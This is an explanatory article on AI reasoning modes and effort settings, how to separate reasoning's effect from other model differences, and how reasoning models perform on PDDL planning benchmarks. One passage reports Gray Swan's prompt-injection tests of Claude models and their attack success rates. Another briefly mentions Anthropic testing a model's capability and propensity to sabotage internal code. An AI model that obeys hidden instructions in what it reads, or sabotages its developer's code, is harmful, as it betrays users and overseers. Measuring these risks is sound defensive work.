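# How reasoning modes change what AI models do on planning and strategic tasks

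## What is a reasoning mode?

A reasoning mode is a setting that determines whether, and how much, an AI language model writes out reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, the model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it may break a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. With reasoning off, it starts its answer immediately. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and maximum. More reasoning takes more time and costs more money, but it usually gives better answers on hard problems. Planning and strategic tasks are natural places to look for the difference, because choosing a good first move depends on thinking through what comes after it.

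### How a trace changes the answer

A language model produces text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run involves a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, so a model that has to start its answer immediately gets one run to settle the first token, whether the question is about the colour of grass or the best order for forty deliveries. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, describes such a model as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

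A trace lets the model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. The guide's example is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. With reasoning on, Claude writes that 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, then that 462 is three times 147 plus 21, then that 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. Each step after the first uses a remainder from the step before, which the model can read from the text instead of having to keep track of it internally. Each extra token also adds another run of computation.

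With reasoning off, a model draws its answer *y* to a question *x* from the distribution p(*y* | *x*). With reasoning on, it first draws a trace *z* from p(*z* | *x*), and then an answer from p(*y* | *x*, *z*). The model's weights, the numbers set during training, can be identical in both cases, with only the text before the answer differing. A trace can also make the answer worse, because the answer will build on a mistake in *z* unless the model corrects it.

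Traces can be long even for easy questions. In a sample from *Thinking*, Google Cloud's guide for business customers, a Gemini model uses 886 tokens to reason about the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, out of 1,525 for the whole exchange. In another sample from the guide, a different Gemini model solves the same equation by factoring, then confirms the result with the quadratic formula, by completing the square, and by substituting the solution back in. OpenAI says its own models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem. It advises developers to leave room for at least 25,000 when they start out, because a model that hits its token limit partway through a trace may return no answer, and the customer still pays.

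Customers pay for this text but mostly don't see it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a second model, and on its recent models it does so only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI hides the raw text from developers who use its API. Outside researchers who quote the "thoughts" of a leading commercial model are therefore usually quoting a summary.

### From a prompt to a setting

Reasoning modes began as a way of writing prompts. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models did much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles when the prompt included a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.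 Both methods brought out an ability the models already had, without retraining them.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, moved the technique from the prompt into the training through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's capability and safety tests at release, that its models learn through this training to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A model trained this way is a reasoning model, and any other is a non-reasoning model, even if a prompt can get it to show some steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with freely downloadable weights, and described how it had trained the model. A related experimental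 model, trained by rewarding correct final answers and proper formatting, had come to write longer and longer traces without being shown how.

Until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a user who wanted reasoning generally picked a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet let users switch reasoning on or off within one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes every Claude model from 3.7 Sonnet up to that point as a hybrid of this kind, with a default mode that answers rapidly and an "extended thinking" mode that deliberates first. The switch is useful for research because it allows a same-model comparison, meaning a test of one set of weights in two or more reasoning modes. Earlier work had mostly compared different models, so the gap between them might not have been due to reasoning.

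Reasoning then became adjustable, rather than just on or off. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accepted a reasoning budget in tokens, which ranged from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced named levels to replace the budget. Anthropic added an effort setting the same month with Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "effort" differently. OpenAI's setting guides how much the model reasons, while Anthropic's governs the whole response. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, a higher level makes Claude reason more, but also read more files, verify more of its work and get further through a task before checking in with the user. Two models set to "high" may therefore be doing quite different things.

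Adaptive reasoning came next. It lets the model decide how long to reason on each request. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant, nominally the fast chat model, as able to decide when to think before responding. Anthropic introduced its version in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the model reasons at length on most queries at the default effort level, high, and is more selective at lower levels. Even with adaptive reasoning on, the model may write no reasoning trace for an easy request.

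A router makes a similar decision from outside the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the product combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand. GPT-5.1 Auto kept this arrangement. A router and adaptive reasoning look much alike to users, but the difference is important in experiments because a router can send the question to a different set of weights.

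### Pro versions

The methods described so far make a single run longer. Developers can also use extra computation beyond a single run. The "Pro" label usually refers to this, though developers disclose little about it. OpenAI confirmed that the Pro version of GPT-5 was its ordinary reasoning model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning computations that run side by side while the model is answering. It did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting, saying that the ordinary version's results were strong proxies. Safety reporting for a later version, GPT-5.4 Pro, was disputed.

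Developers can request pro mode for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models. OpenAI says this mode performs more model work than standard mode and bills for all of it. Its notes on GPT-5.6 add that the user gets back a single final answer. These descriptions don't explain how the system divides the work or arrives at that answer, so assuming it works as GPT-5 Pro did would be a guess. OpenAI does say that pro mode and reasoning effort are independent settings. A model can run in pro mode at medium effort or in standard mode at maximum effort, so a test result that mentions only one setting is incomplete.

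### What the newest models offer

By late 2026, fewer top models let developers turn reasoning off. Anthropic states that developers cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI rejects requests that set effort to "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some smaller and cheaper models still let developers turn reasoning off, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

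The table stops at Gemini 3.8 Flash because the September 2026 version of *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide to these settings, stops there. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), and eight days later introduced Gemini 4 Neon, which it promoted as costing less (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

| Model | Lowest setting | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
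|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive reasoning at low effort | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No reasoning before the answer; progress updates between uses of tools remain | In part, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Above "none" | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | "None" | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | No |
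| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | Google lists no off level |

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's reasoning models had no "none" level until GPT-5.1, which added one and made it the default. A year later, OpenAI's strongest models no longer had it. Anthropic's models had reasoning off by default up to Claude Opus 4.8 and have had it on by default since the Claude 5 generation. Google's Flash models up to version 3.6 had a "minimal" level, which Google Cloud describes as close to a zero budget, but versions 3.7 and 3.8 do not.

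Even in models that still have a reasoning switch, turning it off does not guarantee that no reasoning occurs. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still put reasoning-style text into its answer when its thinking budget is set to zero.

### Planning tasks and strategic tasks

A planning task requires finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Suppose a truck is at a depot and has to take a parcel from a warehouse to a customer across town. The driver can drive, load and unload, but each action has conditions. For example, the driver can load the parcel only where the parcel is. A working plan is to drive to the warehouse, load the parcel, drive to the customer and unload it. Swapping the middle two steps makes the plan fail, although every action still looks reasonable.

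A four-step plan is easy, but if ten actions are possible at every point and the plan needs twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a mistake at step three may not show until step eighteen. Planning is convenient for researchers because a simple program can execute the proposed plan and check whether the parcel arrives.

A strategic task is a problem in which the best choice depends on what other agents choose. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, and each must set a high or low price without knowing what the other will do. If both price high, each earns 10. If both price low, each earns 5. If only one prices low, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Each firm earns more by pricing low whatever its rival does (14 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 2). So if both firms reason correctly about their own profit, each earns 5, when each could have earned 10.

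If the same two firms compete every week, a price cut today can bring retaliation next week, so keeping prices high may become the better choice for both firms, though it is worse for their customers. A program can't mark a price as right or wrong the way it can mark a delivery plan, because the best price depends on the opponent and on how often the two will meet. A high score for the player can also hurt everyone else. Chess counts as strategic under this definition because the opponent's replies decide which plans work, even though chess players plan constantly.

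### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does something in ordinary conditions, without anyone pushing it. The difference is clearest in safety testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the model's capability for sabotage separately from its propensity to sabotage the company's internal code. A model could do well on the first set of tests and never misbehave on the second. A reasoning mode could in principle change either capability or propensity, so a finding that reasoning makes a model "more deceptive" should specify which one changed.

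Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full capability in a test, and it can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic found that replacing the standard scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work) with an experimental one more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one automated test of AI research skills, with no change to the model's weights.

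Evaluators also have to choose the right reasoning mode for their tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for dangerous capabilities, it saved several versions of the model during training, ran the best of them both with and without extended thinking, and counted the scores that any version had achieved. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of the model's capabilities, but a much weaker guide to how the model behaves at the setting a customer uses.

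## How can the effect of reasoning be separated from other differences between models?

Suppose a reasoning model from 2026 solves 80% of a set of delivery-planning problems, while a non-reasoning model from 2024 solves 30%. The newer model's reasoning traces might explain most of that gap or hardly any of it, because the newer model probably also has more parameters, later training data and more training on similar problems. Researchers use five study designs to estimate how much of a difference comes from reasoning, and these designs vary a lot in what else changes between the models or conditions compared.

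| Design | What else may change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models of different generations | Training, data, size, surrounding software | How much better the newer model is |
| Compare sibling releases, one trained to reason and one not | Later training and its data, recommended settings | What a whole training recipe adds, traces included |
| Switch one model's reasoning on and off | Token limits, interface defaults | What the setting does for that model |
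| Sweep one model's effort levels | How much the model does outside the trace | Whether more reasoning keeps helping |
| Prompt a non-reasoning model to work in steps | The wording of the request | What written steps add without training to reason |

### Comparing different models

Comparing model generations is fine for deciding whether to replace an old model, but it can't explain why the new one is better. The scores would look the same whether reasoning traces or better training data caused all of the improvement.

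Sibling releases remove some of these differences. A developer typically trains two versions of one base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. One version reasons at length, and the other, usually called "Instruct", answers more directly. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues tested 15 small open-weight models, including five pairs of siblings matched for size. On average, the reasoning models did better on four of six benchmarks, with gains of about 7 to 11 points on mathematics, visual puzzles and questions about images. They tied with the Instruct models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and did worse on LogiQA2, a logic test, scoring 54.1% against 58.4%. The Instruct models took more shortcuts on LogiQA2, and these often led to correct answers.

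These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning at run time, and Nyandwi and colleagues don't claim that any pair differs by a single stage of training. They also ran the two models in some pairs with different settings. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B could generate up to 40,960 tokens at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1.0. The Instruct version had a limit of 16,384 tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and a penalty for reusing words. Using settings suited to each model is reasonable for comparing them at their best, but it adds possible explanations for the gap.

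Versions of the same model also diverge early in training. In the study, two versions of OLMo-3-7B had been trained only to imitate example answers, with no reinforcement learning yet. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the other. By the time the finished versions are compared on a benchmark, they have learned from different examples and may know different things.

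The look of a trace doesn't settle the matter either. For each behaviour *b*, such as correcting a mistake or expressing doubt, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated what they call its lift:

Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

Reasoning models expressed doubt far more often than their counterparts, but doubt had a lift of −13.9 points in the text-only models. Confidence that matched the strength of the argument had a lift of +79.6, and reasoning models showed it about as often as the others. The +79.6 figure is somewhat suspect because the labels came from another AI model, GPT-4o, which could see the correct answer while judging whether the confidence was justified. GPT-4o rarely gave this label to correct answers that it considered lucky guesses, which is somewhat reassuring, but it also decided which answers were lucky.

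Hard questions can cause both doubt and errors, so the researchers also compared eight traces from one small reasoning model on each of 250 mathematics problems. Within the same problem, traces that expressed doubt were no less accurate than the rest, and traces with a self-correction were correct about 27 percentage points more often. This comparison controls for difficulty, but a trace that is already going well may be more likely to contain a successful correction.

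### Comparing modes of one model

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off keeps the weights fixed, and can reverse a conclusion drawn from comparing different models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) examined a conversational quality that it calls "warm restraint". Separately trained reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 lower than chat models on the study's scale, which suggested that reasoning did serious damage. This apparent damage came from comparing different models. Of 11 models tested in both modes, none was significantly worse with reasoning on, and three were significantly better. The pooled effect was +0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57.

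Similar product names can make separate models look like one model with reasoning switched on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, compared reasoning modes in three Claude models and Qwen3 32B. It left out OLMo 3.1 because the "Think" and "Instruct" versions have separate weights. In all four models compared, sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

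Even if turning reasoning off changed nothing else, comparing a model's two modes would not fully measure the effect of training it to reason, because that training also changes how the model behaves with reasoning off. The difference between modes would understate what the training achieved if the model had learned to spot a good plan immediately, and would overstate what reasoning adds if the developer had put little work into the off mode. A same-model comparison is therefore the right design for a customer choosing a setting, but a weaker one for a developer deciding whether to train a reasoning model at all.

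An effort sweep tests a model at several effort levels, not just with reasoning on and off. A score that rises at every level from low to maximum is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between on and off, and a sweep can also show where extra reasoning stops helping. Researchers should compare results across levels rather than between short and long traces within one level. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so long traces can be associated with wrong answers even when the extra reasoning helps. Anthropic's effort setting affects the whole response, so a sweep of Claude on an agent task measures more than the effect of a longer trace.

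Reasoning settings with similar names are hard to compare across developers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models at light or moderate settings, and the average reasoning trace ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for a Qwen model.

Asking a non-reasoning model to work in steps is the oldest of the five designs, and it can show how writing out steps affects a model that was not specially trained to do so. Its weakness is the control condition, because many ordinary chat models write out steps on mathematics problems without being asked. The two conditions may therefore differ by only a few steps. The same problem arises when the control is a reasoning model with its reasoning mode turned off.

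### Reasoning with the switch off

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how much visible reasoning remains when a developer tries to stop it. This October 2026 study used six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from two yes/no benchmarks, two multiple-choice benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. There were six conditions:

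1. Reasoning on, with no extra instruction.
2. Reasoning off, with no extra instruction.
3. Reasoning off, with the instruction "Think step by step."
4. Reasoning off, with permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation.
5. Reasoning off, with an instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning.
6. Reasoning off, with the start of the answer already filled in. The model had to continue from "The answer is" and an open answer box.

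GPT-5.5 then classified the text before each answer by whether it contained at least one step of inference about the question. Restating the question didn't count. GPT-5.5 wasn't told which model or condition the text came from. Five people labelled a sample of 600 responses, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's on 98.8% of them on average.

The first two columns of figures below cover all six models and show how many responses contained visible reasoning. The accuracy columns cover the four models that the researchers could test with a prefilled answer.

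| Question type | Visible reasoning, switch off | Visible reasoning, also told to answer directly | Accuracy, switch off | Accuracy, answer prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

On open-ended questions, switching reasoning off moved it from a separate trace into the answer and removed very little of it. The type of answer requested also affects how often visible reasoning appears, even when the question stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of numerical multiple-choice questions to ask for other types of answer, and tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. Visible reasoning appeared in 87% of the multiple-choice responses, 37% when the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself.

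The instruction to answer directly reduced average accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points in the five models that can turn reasoning fully off. The losses occurred in the models that actually stopped writing out their work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B answered without showing any work 93% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. GPT-5.4 always answered this way and lost 22.7 points. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models almost never obeyed the instruction, and their accuracy barely changed.

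Some of the accuracy loss in the prefilled condition came from models leaving the answer box empty or never closing it, which the researchers marked as wrong. About 7% of yes/no responses had unusable boxes, which could account for most of the 9-point fall in accuracy on those questions. Only 6% of open-ended responses had them, so they explain little of the 51-point fall there. The prefilled runs also used a different version of DeepSeek and different token limits for two of the Qwen models, so the sizes of these losses are less certain than their pattern.

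The step-by-step condition measures how much writing out steps helps without the official reasoning mode. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 71.3% with reasoning off, 75.7% with the step-by-step instruction and 81.5% with reasoning on. On GSM8K, where the model already wrote out its work with reasoning off, the instruction added less than one point.

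Lei and colleagues didn't test planning tasks, but a plan is an open-ended answer, so models will probably reason visibly while writing one even with reasoning mode off. Comparing the two modes would then measure only what a longer, separate trace adds to reasoning already shown in the answer, and would tend to understate the full effect of reasoning. Forcing the model to answer with no visible working gives a purer control, but customers rarely use a model that way. The study also counted only visible text, so it can't rule out intermediate computation when a model gives a bare answer.

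Other studies have also found that models may still reason at their off or lowest setting. Madur notes that Gemini 3 Flash still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 in a "non-thinking" configuration in which the model still reasoned but its trace was not recorded. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) looked for words that signal reflection and found none in the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode. The hybrid Qwen3-8B produced them on all three benchmarks, and the study's judge classed its output as implicit reasoning.

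Training can also change what "off" means. Suppose a developer trains a hybrid model with reasoning off and its scores in that mode improve. It may have learned to solve more problems directly, or it may have started reasoning again inside its answers. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) sets out a way to tell these apart. Let *Y*(θ, π) be accuracy with weights θ and reasoning engagement π, meaning how far the model is using the computation associated with its reasoning mode. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the total gain splits into two parts:

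*Y*(θ₁, π₁) − *Y*(θ₀, π₀) = [*Y*(θ₁, π₀) − *Y*(θ₀, π₀)] + [*Y*(θ₁, π₁) − *Y*(θ₁, π₀)]

The first bracket is the gain with engagement held at its old level, and the second is the gain from the extra engagement. Researchers can estimate the missing value, *Y*(θ₁, π₀), by returning the trained model's engagement to its old level without changing its weights. In a hypothetical case where accuracy rose from 60% to 75% after training and fell to 63% when engagement was lowered, 12 of the 15 points would come from renewed reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that such leakage accounts for a large part of the improvement in its experiments. A new release may therefore score better in off mode because that mode now contains more reasoning.

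### A switch that was never off

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if a model runs in a different mode from the one on the label. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measured how well Claude models resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Its results listed runs with and without thinking separately. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that Gray Swan had found a mistake in results published in earlier system cards. The Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive reasoning.

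The cause was that Claude 5 models reason by default. Gray Swan's runs didn't set reasoning explicitly, so both rows contained models that could reason. Madur turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by leaving the setting out, which worked because that older model doesn't reason by default. The same code would leave reasoning on in a Claude 5 model. Counting the reasoning tokens in each run would reveal the problem.

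The corrected results show that this kind of error can hide large differences between having reasoning on and off. When Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts with reasoning off and 0.18% with it on. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 4.86% and 2.25%. In coding tasks against a stronger attacker, reasoning cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5%, but the rate against Opus 5 was slightly higher with reasoning on (90.9%) than with it off (84.9%).

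The Opus 5 coding results can also involve two sets of weights, as with a router, because Anthropic's safety software can pass a risky-looking request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding test with a weaker version of the attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5, and none of those to requests sent to Sonnet 5. The Sonnet 5 figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of the reasoning mode itself in coding.

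### Truncated traces and unequal limits

When a reasoning trace reaches the token limit before the model answers, the scorer may record a failure. Someone reading only the final scores would conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem, when it may have just run out of tokens. This affects hard problems most, because they tend to produce the longest traces.

Truncation probably distorted one comparison in *Thinking Inertia*. Lei and colleagues gave the two smaller Qwen3 models a limit of 4,096 tokens with reasoning on and 1,024 with it off. On MATH, a set of competition problems, reasoning appeared to make both models much worse. Qwen3-4B scored 55.3% with reasoning on and 69.1% with it off, while Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% and 72.3%. The largest Qwen3 model had 8,192 tokens in both modes, and its gap was only 2.6 points. This pattern suggests that 4,096 tokens may have been too few for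 the smaller models to finish reasoning and answer, though the scores alone can't prove it.

Dropping the unfinished runs can be just as misleading. For example, a model might solve 70 of 100 problems with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it might hit the limit on 20 problems and solve 64 of the other 80. Reasoning then appears to lower the score from 70% to 64% if unfinished runs count as failures, or raise it to 80% if they are dropped. But dropping them removes 20 problems, probably hard ones, from only the reasoning-on score.

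Giving both conditions the same token limit isn't neutral, because it tests whether reasoning is a good use of a fixed number of tokens. Testing what a model can do when it finishes reasoning requires raising the limit until truncation is rare, which means the reasoning condition will use more computation. Both tests are reasonable, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Testing the same tasks in both modes

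Once the settings are right, the researcher still has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose one model attempts 200 planning tasks with reasoning on and the same 200 with it off. It solves 40 tasks only with reasoning on and 15 only with it off. On the other 145, the result is the same in both modes. The gain is:

(40 − 15) / 200 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points

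The standard error, which measures how much this gain would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, is:

√(40 + 15 − (40 − 15)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.036

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 points, so the benefit is plausibly between roughly 5 and 20 points. Reasoning very likely helps on tasks like these, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

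Now suppose the researcher had used a different set of 200 tasks for each mode. To calculate that interval we need the overall scores, so let the model solve 85 of the 145 unchanged tasks in both modes and fail the other 60 in both. It then scores 62.5% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. The gain is still 12.5 points, but the standard error becomes:

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.049

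With separate sets of tasks, the interval widens to nearly plus or minus 10 points, because one mode might happen to get easier tasks. When both modes get the same tasks, each task's difficulty affects both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when we subtract. In this example, the researcher would need about 370 separate tasks per mode to match the precision of 200 shared ones. The advantage of sharing tasks shrinks if success in one mode is a poor predictor of success in the other.

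*SyntaxBench* tests for statistical significance with McNemar's test, which likewise uses only the tasks where the two modes disagree. For the planning example, with its 40 to 15 split, the p-value is about 0.001, meaning that a split at least this uneven would be very unlikely if neither mode had an advantage. The test can detect harm from reasoning as easily as benefit. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings read the same backwards, with four worked examples in the prompt. The model was right 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on, a net loss of about 53 strings.

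The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so it doesn't account for a mislabelled switch or a token limit that is too low. A model may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next in the same mode, so some of the 40 gains could become losses, and some of the 15 losses gains, if the researcher repeated the test. Running every task several times in each mode and averaging each task's results by mode before subtracting reduces that noise. Treating five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks would make the interval much narrower than it should be.

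## How much does reasoning improve planning?

Reasoning models solve far more planning tasks than earlier non-reasoning models. In one demanding test, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. It is harder to say how much of that improvement comes from reasoning, because few formal planning studies compare the same model in different reasoning modes. Studies of agents that act over many steps offer better comparisons, but in those studies the effect of reasoning depends heavily on what the model can remember between steps.

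### How a program checks a plan

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Each task has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them and the actions available. The task file names the actual objects and gives the starting state and the goal. A domain file for deliveries might define driving like this:

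```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The words with question marks are variables. To drive, the truck must be in the first city, and a road must connect that city to the second. Afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a set it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible only if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and it then produces a new state:

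*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is valid if every action is possible when it is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. If a truck drives off before loading its parcel, the drive is possible, but the plan fails because the precondition for loading is no longer true.

The International Planning Competition checks plans automatically with a program called VAL. A nearly correct plan gets no credit, so long plans require high accuracy at each step. A model that got each action right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct 200-step plan only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

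Changing the names in a PDDL file, such as replacing every "truck" with "xq7", makes no difference to VAL or to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the formal rules. But a language model was trained on a lot of text about trucks and may use the word as a clue. Researchers therefore often also test models on a copy of each task with the names disguised.

### From five blocks to 477

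OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, did much worse on a planning test when the names in the problems were disguised. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Blocksworld is part of PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. The model solved 97.8% of the standard problems, but 52.8% when the names were replaced with unrelated English words.

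Those problems were small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) uses much harder ones. It has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the elevator problem Miconic, and Childsnack, a problem about making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps.

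Each model received the two PDDL files, a worked example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. Any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The researchers then retested the language models with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string.

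| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the best planner by only 11 tasks out of 360. That is about 3 percentage points, or roughly one standard error if we treat the two scores as separate samples. The lead also comes from a few domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 tasks to 23 on Childsnack and by 45 to 30 on Spanner, which involves collecting tools to tighten nuts. Scorpion Maidu did much better on Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, by 31 to 16, and on Miconic, by 45 to 36. Someone who knew in advance which of the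 three planners was best in each domain could have used them to solve 253 tasks. Still, a general-purpose language model that roughly matches competition winners at planning is a big change from GPT-3.5, which solved nothing.

The random strings hurt the older reasoning models most. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with the names replaced. That is probably luck, and it shows roughly how much results can vary when each task is attempted only once.

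A model might also recognise a disguised puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that it often identified the puzzle from its structure, for example by working out that a grid with pushable objects was Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the strong results, because the model lost a net seven tasks in each group of four.

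Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Some of its failures on these tasks may therefore have occurred because its reasoning was cut off, rather than because it produced a wrong plan.

The successful plans were often long. Several had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's plans for Miconic had 1,729. But a long plan can come from a simple method. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This always works, but it can waste many moves when some blocks are already in the right place. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

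### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1

Corrêa and colleagues say that GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 is likely due to its training for problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Although the two models were released about four months apart in 2025, they have different weights, and the study didn't run GPT-5 with less reasoning.

Part of the 185-task gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 could come from improvements other than the addition of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reason before they answer, yet the newer model solved 84 more tasks, so something other than the presence of a reasoning trace produced that gain.

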